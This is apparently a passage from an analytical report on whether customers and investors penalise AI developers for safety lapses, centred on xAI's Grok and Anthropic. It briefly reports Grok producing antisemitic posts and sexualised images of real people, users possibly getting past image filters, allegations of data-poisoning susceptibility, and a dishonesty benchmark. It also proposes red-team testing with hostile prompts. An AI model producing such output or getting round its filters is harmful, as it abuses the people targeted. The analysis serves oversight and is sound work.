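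The rival explanation is that Anthropic was better at coding when companies began spending heavily on AI for it. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Menlo estimates that coding makes up $34 billion of the $77.3 billion market for AI applications. It treats Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as the turning point, because the model could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Traffic from AI agents on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, tripled the following week. Anthropic's share on Ramp rose from 14.3 per cent in October 2025 to 24.4 per cent in February 2026.

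Codex's lower price does not refute this. Engineers were among Claude's earliest enthusiasts and could have stayed with a tool they knew after a rival caught up.

xAI's own growth is the strongest reason to prefer the coding explanation. Kharazian thinks it could be the next Anthropic because it is following a similar path, with a good coding product and then a popular agent. If a developer with one of the worst safety records in the industry can win businesses that way, Anthropic did not need its reputation for safety to do the same. That reputation may still have helped with some buyers, especially in the spring of 2026. It may also have helped in a narrower sense, since a company that lets an agent loose on its own files has a selfish interest in a careful developer.

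Better data could show whether safety or coding explains Anthropic's lead. Customer-support teams accounted for 13.3 per cent of the spending Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June. These teams write little code and often use models to deal with the public. If safety attracts customers, Anthropic should do better against similarly priced rivals in these teams than among engineers, and xAI should do worse. If coding explains Anthropic's lead, the lead should be smaller in these teams.

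Daily spending records, which Ramp's software for managing token spending already collects, would help too. A researcher could measure how companies that paid both xAI and a rival before the image scandal divided their work between the two in the weeks before and after it. Comparing the same companies over a few weeks would control for most differences between buyers and pick up partial cuts that the AI Index misses. The test would have to avoid weeks with a major model release, which rules out July 2025.

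Researchers could run an experiment that shows purchasing managers pairs of invented suppliers, with price, coding scores and safety record varied at random. They could then calculate how large a discount the supplier with the bad safety record would need to offer to win the sale. The managers might claim to care more about safety than they do when spending their own budgets, so the result would be an upper estimate of that discount.

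## Investors in AI developers

In 2025 the part of SpaceX that makes Grok and runs X took in $3.2 billion and spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other equipment, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). Revenue from customers could not cover that spending, so investors had far more power over xAI than any bank or agency that used its chatbot. If investors had withheld money after a safety lapse, xAI would probably have had to slow down within months.

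### A legal bill and a loss of trust

After a safety lapse, investors may expect lawsuits and fines and pay less for the developer's shares, with a discount roughly equal to the loss they expect. Investors impose a reputational penalty only if they distrust the developer itself, in which case they may refuse to invest, demand a higher return or insist on safeguards first.

A small loss of trust could cost a company more than a large legal bill. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 at $135 each, valuing the company at $1.765 trillion. If investors had expected claims over Grok's sexualised images to cost $5 billion, that would have been 0.28 per cent of the company's value, or 38 cents a share.

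Suppose instead that investors had expected no legal costs but trusted the company slightly less. A common formula values a company with steadily growing profits at P/(r − g), where P is next year's profit, r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the growth rate. If r − g is 4 per cent and distrust adds a tenth of a percentage point to r, the company's value falls by 2.4 per cent. For SpaceX, that would be $43 billion, or about $3.30 a share. SpaceX's profits are far from steady, so this is only a rough guide to the scale of the effect.

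### Money raised after each lapse

xAI raised $10 billion at the start of July 2025, a week before Grok praised Hitler, so that deal doesn't show how investors reacted. In September, CNBC reported that xAI was raising another $10 billion at a valuation of $200 billion, which Musk denied. SpaceX's accounts, which now include xAI's, show that private investors did put in a great deal of money that year. The two companies' preferred stock, which they sold to private investors, rose from $20.9 billion at the end of 2024 to $38.8 billion at the end of 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from xAI, because SpaceX's own preferred stock barely changed. Some of that money may have arrived before the posts.

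On 6 January 2026, during the image scandal, xAI announced that it had completed a $20 billion Series E funding round. It had already issued 179.2 million Series E shares by 31 December, so some investors had committed before the scandal broke. The investors may therefore have been less indifferent to the scandal than the announcement date suggests.

Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, is a better test because it extended more credit to xAI during the scandal. It began leasing AI hardware to xAI in October 2025, under arrangements that SpaceX records as loans. The companies agreed on another lease in January and amended it on 18 February. xAI's debt to Valor doubled from $4.5 billion at the end of December to $9 billion at the end of March, and in April Valor agreed to a further lease with $6.6 billion of payments.

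Interest on the Valor leases came to $186 million in the first quarter of 2026, which implies a yearly rate of at least about 8 per cent. A lender would charge a company losing billions of dollars a high rate like this whatever its chatbot had done. Valor is also not neutral, because its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February, while governments were investigating the images. Press reports put xAI's value in the deal at $250 billion, more than the figure reported in September. But Musk controlled both companies, so the price did not reflect an independent buyer's judgement. The merger also made it harder for investors to single out Grok, because anyone who wanted a share of SpaceX's profitable satellite-internet business, Starlink, now had to invest in the chatbot too.

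SpaceX's June share sale raised $75 billion, or $86.25 billion if the banks used their option to buy extra shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The prospectus listed 23 banks. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) had argued that the sale depended more on expected growth and "investor servility to Musk" than on the existing business. If so, many buyers were not studying Grok's record closely.

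The scandal over sexualised images of children did not leave the company short of capital, since five months later it raised 23 times its AI segment's yearly revenue in one sale. But the sale shows only that enough investors were willing to buy at that price. The lapses could have lowered the price without stopping the deal, and funds that turn down an investment seldom announce it.

### SpaceX's warnings to investors

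SpaceX warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes in the 1 June amendment to its *Form S-1* (2026), which was first dated 20 May. It said the modes were meant to give users more flexibility but carried a heightened risk of explicit, exploitative or abusive output. It warned that business partners or countries might limit the modes, that new laws might force it to restrict or withdraw them, and that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores for breaking content rules. SpaceX described the modes as current products, so it was still offering them despite knowing the risk.

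Besides the investigations into sexual deepfakes, the company disclosed that Ireland's data-protection authority had opened a large inquiry in February into how Grok used Europeans' personal data. The Jerusalem Post listed further investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California, and reported that Musk had ignored a summons from French prosecutors.

SpaceX added that regulators could shut it out of some markets and had already done so. Satter, Wang and Dastin, who reported on the filing for Reuters in April, could not establish whether this applied to all of SpaceX or only xAI. Being shut out of a country would cost SpaceX little if it lost only Grok's users there, but could cost much more if it also lost Starlink's customers. Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in August 2024 over alleged violations by X, even though SpaceX did not own X at the time.

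SpaceX warned that advertisers generally have no long-term commitment to X and can cut their spending at any time. It also said that offensive content could drive away users and damage X's brand. The company acknowledged that it had fewer AI customers than some competitors and that Grok had faced allegations of being susceptible to data poisoning, a weakness that government testers had reported.

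Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or roughly $3.7 billion. The company warned that the government could end its contracts at will and that these relationships might depend on which party held power. Most of the contracts are for launches and spacecraft, so an agency that ended its contracts because it disliked Grok would lose those services.

These warnings told investors about the lapses, but they are not a penalty, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves in court. SpaceX's list also includes solar storms and collisions with space debris. The company said that it mentioned past events only as examples, and that readers should not infer from them whether a risk had occurred. Investors would have penalized SpaceX if the warnings had led them to pay less for its shares.

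### The litigation reserve

At the end of 2025, SpaceX had reserved $530 million for litigation losses that it considered probable and could reasonably estimate. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* describes the money as partly for complaints about Grok's sexualised images, but SpaceX's legal notes give only a total and do not attribute any of it to Grok.

Much of the reserve was probably unrelated to Grok. A Texas court had already awarded $172 million, including interest, against Twitter in a patent case. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, xAI and Musk €120 million (about $140 million) for breaking rules on online platforms. If SpaceX had reserved the full amount for both, they would make up nearly three-fifths of the total. The first image lawsuit that SpaceX listed dates from 23 January 2026, after the accounting year ended, although companies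 can adjust year-end figures for later news.

By the end of March, proposed class actions by two women and a case brought by the city of Baltimore were under way over the images. SpaceX's reserve had fallen despite these cases, and it had fallen again by the company's August report, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

| Reserve reported for | Amount | Share of the $75 billion raised |
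|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $530 million | 0.71% |
| 31 March 2026 | $399 million | 0.53% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $354 million | 0.47% |

The fall suggests that the image cases had added little to the reserve, though SpaceX may have settled or paid other claims. The cases could still be expensive, because SpaceX said it could not estimate the possible losses on other matters, and a company does not reserve for a loss it cannot estimate. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) includes the Grok deepfakes among the disputes described in the August report.

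Even if the whole $530 million had been for Grok, it would have come to four cents on a $135 share. Investors could have fully reflected that amount in the share price without asking whether xAI had become more careful.

### Founder control and index funds

Shareholders who dislike how a company behaves can vote against its managers or sell their shares. At SpaceX, holders of Class A shares, which the public can buy, have little voting power. In October 2026 the company had 8.25 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion Class B shares with ten votes each, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class A shares made up 61 per cent of the total but carried only 13 per cent of the votes. Even if every Class A shareholder voted to end "Spicy" mode, the Class B shareholders could defeat them.

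Musk held 85.1 per cent of the votes when SpaceX filed its prospectus, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Class B shareholders also elect most of the board. Shareholder pressure seems to have been a major reason listed importers dropped suppliers that mistreated workers or polluted, but Musk's control makes such pressure much weaker at SpaceX.

An index fund cannot choose to sell a company's shares, because it holds the companies on a published list in set proportions. If SpaceX makes up 2 per cent of an index, a $100 billion fund that tracks it holds $2 billion of SpaceX shares whether or not its managers trust Grok. The fund's purchases also support the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that SpaceX would be an early test of new rules for adding companies to indexes, and that Anthropic and OpenAI might benefit from the example. An index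 fund can still vote its shares, but its votes are part of that 13 per cent.

Investors still have some leverage. One of Musk's share awards pays out in twelve steps as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, provided the company also builds huge data centres in space. A lower share price would cost Musk money, though neither condition concerns model safety. SpaceX may also need to raise more money. It had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, which would cover about five quarters of capital spending at the early 2026 rate.

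Income from its rivals makes that less urgent for SpaceX. Computing leases and the purchase of Cursor, a coding-software company, helped SpaceX's AI revenue nearly triple to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). If Anthropic paid its full $1.25 billion a month, it supplied almost half of that revenue. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may have more power over SpaceX's AI income than any shareholder except Musk. Anthropic signed in May 2026, four months after the image scandal, when it badly needed computing power.

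### Share prices after AI incidents

Economists have studied fraud and pollution with share-price comparisons called event studies. Researchers cannot run one directly for Grok's two major lapses, because in July 2025 and January 2026 xAI was a private company with no daily share price.

SpaceX has had a public share price since June 2026, but the price moves too much for a modest loss of trust after a single incident to be visible. To value Musk's share awards, SpaceX assumed that its shares would have a volatility of 45 per cent a year, based on similar companies. That is about 2.8 per cent a day, after dividing by the square root of the 252 trading days in a year. A one-day fall would have to exceed roughly 5.6 per cent before a researcher could be 95 per cent confident that it was more than ordinary movement. A fall of that size from the offer price would reduce the company's market value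 by $98 billion. Allowing for movements in the wider market would lower the threshold, but probably not enough to detect the effect of a $5 billion legal bill.

Combining many incidents helps because the random movements partly cancel out. With N incidents at similarly volatile companies, the threshold falls to 5.6/√N per cent, so researchers would need about 125 incidents to detect an average loss of half a per cent. They would also have to discard incidents that coincided with other news, such as a major model release or quarterly results, and AI developers produce such news constantly. A useful study would separate incidents that harmed customers from those that harmed outsiders, since an average over both could hide a large loss from one type.

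SpaceX's shares since its IPO show how hard it is to isolate investors' reaction to a safety lapse. They closed at $125.33 on 4 August, up 9.4 per cent in a day but still below the offer price, then fell more than 8 per cent in after-hours trading, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Investors were waiting for the company's results and for Musk to deliver advances in AI. A researcher who found that a Grok lapse was first reported that day could not have separated its effect on the share price from the effects of the results and of expectations about AI.

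### Pressure on Anthropic over its safeguards

Investors can also push a developer to be less cautious. In March 2026, after the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic, some of the company's investors reportedly urged it to calm the dispute. They had good reason to worry, since Anthropic was forecasting losses of billions of dollars. An investor might only have wanted Amodei to stop arguing in public, not to drop the company's two limits, but the investors were still putting pressure on a company that had kept a safeguard.

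Anthropic kept its limits, and investors continued to fund it. In late May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, while its annualised revenue had grown from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion, according to Particle News. The investors may have admired Anthropic's stand or just wanted a share of that growth. A court had already suspended the main restrictions before the round, so it does not show how investors would have treated Anthropic if it had been fully blacklisted.

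Some commentators expected shareholders to penalize Anthropic for caution once it was listed. Axios suggested that investors might discount its shares because, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh other interests against theirs. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* said analysts might call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model first. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents and testing, but also to ask whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models. These are predictions, and the May valuation gives little sign of a large discount.

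Anthropic warns in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company discloses less about what preventing such risks might cost shareholders. After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does.

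A company selling shares has reasons to write this way, since warning about extinction protects it in court and promising to give up revenue for safety might put off investors. But if Anthropic later delays a profitable model, shareholders who read the prospectus may feel that the company did not prepare them for the loss.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public. The filing focuses on investors because its purpose is to disclose what might reduce the value of the company's shares.

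Anthropic's founders have also protected themselves from shareholders. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. A class of shares held mainly by strategic business partners normally carries no votes. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, so shareholders could not easily put pressure on it by withholding money.

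Founder control therefore lets the founders of Anthropic and SpaceX decide how cautious to be. It protects Anthropic from investors who want less caution and SpaceX from investors who want more. Anthropic's founders are as free to relax its safeguards as to keep them, although Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain power as founders leave.

### Investors with safety concerns of their own

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, acted on a safety concern in June 2026, when its chief executive complained to officials about Claude Fable 5. The government's response took the model offline and alarmed other investors. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, predicted in Fortune (2026) that such standoffs would recur and warned that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. That hesitation would reflect concern about a government order, whose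 cost investors can estimate as they would a legal bill, rather than a loss of trust in the developer.

AllMind reports that Amazon raised the stated value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion that same quarter. An investor with so much at stake might prefer to raise concerns privately with the developer before going to the government.

An investor could also attach conditions to its money. Amazon had $15 billion left on a funding facility at the end of July, according to AllMind. An investor that pays in instalments could require a developer to pass an outside safety test before each payment, or reserve the right to inspect its records after a lapse. Such terms would work best before a company lists its shares, while it still has to negotiate with a few large investors. They would also be good evidence that the investor distrusts the developer, because an investor that cared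 only about the legal bill could ask for a lower price instead.

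## What xAI changed after its lapses

A penalty from buyers or investors makes the public safer only if it leads the developer to change something. After a lapse like Grok's praise of Hitler, a developer could delete the instructions that caused it, build a version with stronger safeguards for banks and government agencies, or change how it trains, tests and releases all its models, which would make other faults less likely. xAI has done some of each since May 2025, but the changes it made across all its models mostly concern weapons and cyberattacks, which had nothing to do with its two worst lapses.

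### The promises of May 2025

xAI made three promises on 15 May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide". It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on changes. It would add checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, because whoever made the change had got round the existing process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It would also have a team watching around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

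The weakness was at least three months old by then. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

The Hitler posts came less than eight weeks after xAI made these promises. Publishing the prompts would have helped outsiders spot the new line about politically incorrect claims. But xAI blamed old instructions in the code that governed how Grok interpreted posts, and outsiders could not have caught those unless xAI had published that code as well. The update went live despite the promised checks, so either the checks did not cover it or a reviewer approved it. Grok also kept posting for hours after xAI's staff had noticed the bad replies, so the round-the-clock monitoring team, if it existed by then, was slow to act.

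xAI removed the faulty instructions again in July. By then it had blamed changes to Grok's instructions or code for three embarrassments in about five months, and fixing each one had not prevented the next.

### The risk management framework

A risk management framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and when it will hold back a model. In February 2025, xAI (2025) released a draft that applied only to models not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. The finished version came out on 20 August, more than three months late and six weeks after the Hitler posts. xAI's first model card, for Grok 4, is dated the same day, though xAI had released the model on 9 July.

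In the August framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

Such numbers let outsiders check whether a company keeps its word, but both limits were loose. If a model answered just under 5 per cent of restricted questions at random, someone who asked 14 would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied 49 times in 100 on MASK would pass. ailabwatch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own, and that the framework would do very little to reduce risk.

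Neither limit would have stopped the Hitler posts, because a chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents can still abuse Jewish people. xAI also presented Grok's place on X as a safety measure, saying that public scrutiny there helped it find risks and respond quickly. On 8 July, however, people were reading Grok's antisemitic posts while xAI was still working out what to do.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

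Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company resisted safety work while it was making these promises. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in California, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising concerns about Grok. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, contains his allegations, which are not court findings.

Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about 30 employees. He says that in December, after the release of an image generator, he complained that safety work had too few resources. In June 2025 he began studying Grok's political and racial bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and warned his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, about their findings. Ba allegedly resisted guardrails for Grok 4 and told Kim and others that "AI safety is useless". Kim says Musk expected proper testing and had to intervene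 in August when Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that EU rules required.

Kim also disputes xAI's explanation of the Hitler posts. He blames clumsy instructions that xAI used to counter a suspected bias in Grok instead of fixing the bias itself. If he is right, removing those instructions left the original problem in place. He says he later confirmed that the newest model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups because of how xAI had trained it, and that he sent a written report to the legal department in August. GSA was checking Grok for systematic bias around the same time. Its testers would have found the report useful, but Kim does not claim that anyone outside xAI received it.

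Kim moved to the safety team full-time after the July posts, which suggests xAI was putting more effort into changing the model itself. On 15 September, the week Kim was due to present his work to xAI's leaders, Ba fired him, saying the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for firing Kim. Kim says most of the safety team later left.

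xAI had promised in its framework, published 26 days before the firing, that employees could report breaches of it anonymously and be protected from retaliation. That promise may not have covered Kim, who raised his concerns openly and was working largely on racial bias, which the framework barely addresses. But an employee who saw what happened to him might not have relied on the promise.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), and no later reply is known. Kim has reasons to make xAI look bad. He wants damages, including for shares he says he lost, and he is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers he describes. But he names the people he spoke to and describes a written report, so xAI should be able to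 disprove much of his account if it is false. His claim about the safety team matters most here, because xAI could hardly make its testing more thorough while losing most of the people who did it.

### Limits on the image tools

xAI already had filters for some abusive requests before the image scandal of January 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, lists child sexual abuse material among the subjects its input filters were meant to reject. About six weeks later, people were using Grok's image tools to make sexualised pictures of children. Either xAI had not put equivalent filters on those tools or users had got past them.

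Musk announced that month that only paying customers could use the tools. This restriction reduces the number of people who can misuse them and makes those people easier to trace. But a paywall alone does not stop subscribers from undressing someone in a photograph, and it gives people who want to do that a reason to subscribe. SpaceX was still offering the "Spicy" image mode in June.

### Frameworks written for regulators

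xAI has revised its framework at least twice since August 2025, and each time it pointed to a regulator's rules. In the version of 30 December, xAI (2025) declared that the framework complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect two days later. The August version had focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December xAI adopted the Act's definition of a catastrophe, which includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also added periodic audits to enforce the framework, but kept the two numerical limits.

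On 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) reorganised the framework around four risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. xAI promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and said it would release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. This release condition was firmer than in earlier versions, where xAI had said a model's benefits might outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark.

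But xAI removed both numerical limits. Under the December version, a model with a dishonesty rate of 55 per cent on MASK would have broken xAI's own rule. Now xAI decides what is acceptable without publishing a figure that outsiders could use to challenge it. xAI also dropped its promise to protect employees from retaliation, three weeks after Kim filed his lawsuit. The timing may be a coincidence, since xAI rewrote most of the document.

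xAI's model cards changed as well. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company set out to assess the model's safety, including its potential for use in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But it described the primary purpose of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* as detailing the model's capabilities, to show where it would be most useful. (SpaceXAI is a trading name of xAI.) This does not mean that xAI stopped testing for safety, but it does suggest that the card was written more for customers choosing a model.

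None of the three finished frameworks treats racist abuse or sexualised images of real people as a main risk. If xAI had been responding mainly to anger over its two worst lapses, it would probably have started with those risks.

### Outside assessments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025 the panel ranked xAI fourth of eight, highest among the companies that received a D or D-minus, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2026 xAI had fallen to seventh with a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

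xAI had updated its framework and published more model cards between the two assessments, so more paperwork did not improve its grade. The rewritten framework of June probably came too late to count. Part of the fall in rank reflects competitors' improvement, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth, but xAI's own grade also fell. The reviewers are strict with everyone. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored above D-plus for existential safety, meaning its plans for preventing catastrophe.

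The panel relies on published material and companies' answers to a survey, so it can miss good and bad practice inside a company. Tests of the models are better evidence, and the poor results GSA and Microsoft reported in 2026 also give little sign of broad improvement. Neither set of tests can show whether Grok improved from a worse starting point.

### Who prompted each change

| Date | Change | Most likely source of pressure |
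|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Published prompts, stricter review, monitoring team | Public anger |
| 8 July 2025 | Removal of instructions blamed for the Hitler posts | Public anger |
| 20 August 2025 | Finished framework and first model card | Unknown |
| September 2025 | Work with Microsoft on Grok 4 for Azure | A cloud platform |
| 30 December 2025 | Revised framework | California law |
| January 2026 | Image tools limited to paying customers | Public anger or regulators |
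| 30 June 2026 | Rewritten framework | The EU's code |

xAI's own words support several of these attributions. In May 2025 it expressed the hope that publishing its prompts would "help strengthen your trust in Grok", according to IT-Online. That appeal was to the public, but Microsoft may have wanted reassurance too, since it announced four days later that Azure would sell Grok 3. The two later frameworks cite the rules they follow, which is the clearest evidence that anybody outside xAI influenced its general policies.

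The reason for the August framework is less clear. xAI had promised it in February, so the July posts cannot be the only reason it exists, but they may be why xAI finally finished it. Microsoft was holding back Grok 4 that month and GSA was reviewing the model, so a published framework would have been useful to show both. Pressure from European regulators is just as plausible an explanation, and xAI gave no reason for the timing.

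Public outrage and official investigations came at almost the same time in January 2026, so their effects on the image tools cannot be separated. Apple or Google could also have demanded the limits on those tools through their app stores, but neither is known to have done so.

Investors had a chance to press for changes before SpaceX's share sale in June. A group of nonprofits warned them that xAI's safety record could become a liability, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. xAI rewrote its framework soon after the sale, when SpaceX already had the investors' money, but it based the new version on the EU's code.

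Microsoft is therefore the only business partner with a good claim to have changed anything, and most of its known changes were to its own version of Grok. Other customers may have asked for improvements privately. Some of xAI's commitments seem designed for buyers who find safeguards a nuisance. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, SpaceXAI promised never to switch users silently to another model, and said its goal was to preserve legitimate uses such as engineering, research and creative work.

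### A separate version for institutions

If institutions can buy a safer Grok, they have less reason to care what the public version does. xAI's frameworks allow for this. Since August 2025 they have stated that consumers using xAI's mobile apps may get different features from "sophisticated businesses", and that only trusted partners and government agencies may get a model's full functionality. According to the SpaceXAI card, xAI also planned to release Grok 4.5 to other customers before adding it to its consumer apps and X, so the two groups may not be using the same model.

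Grok for Government is a poor example of a safer version built after a lapse, because xAI seems to have been preparing to sell to government agencies before the Hitler posts. The version on Azure supports the objection better, because Microsoft's filter and locked safety prompt do not cover the chatbot on X.

A version for institutions can also have fewer safeguards. In the August and December frameworks, xAI reserved the right to let some vetted users, including large enterprise customers under contract, get answers to requests that its models would normally treat as posing a risk of mass violence. It gave scientific risk assessment as an example. A buyer like the Pentagon, which insisted on being allowed any lawful use, might get fewer refusals from a separate version, and xAI would have no reason to make the public version safer.

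The objection is weaker where the versions share an underlying model. If a buyer persuades xAI to train Grok to refuse dangerous requests more often, people on X also benefit once xAI gives them the new model. Microsoft's work with xAI on Grok 4 could have had this effect, but Microsoft found that later models did poorly, which suggests that any shared improvement was modest.

Outside testers could measure how much of the improvement is shared across versions of Grok by sending the same hostile prompts to three versions of each new model: the chatbot on X, the model with no system prompt, and the copy on Azure. If only the Azure copy improved from one release to the next, Microsoft's safeguards would be protecting only its own customers. If the model with no system prompt improved as well, xAI would have changed the model itself. That would not prove that buyers caused the change, but a contract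 that required the improvement before xAI made it would be good evidence that they did.
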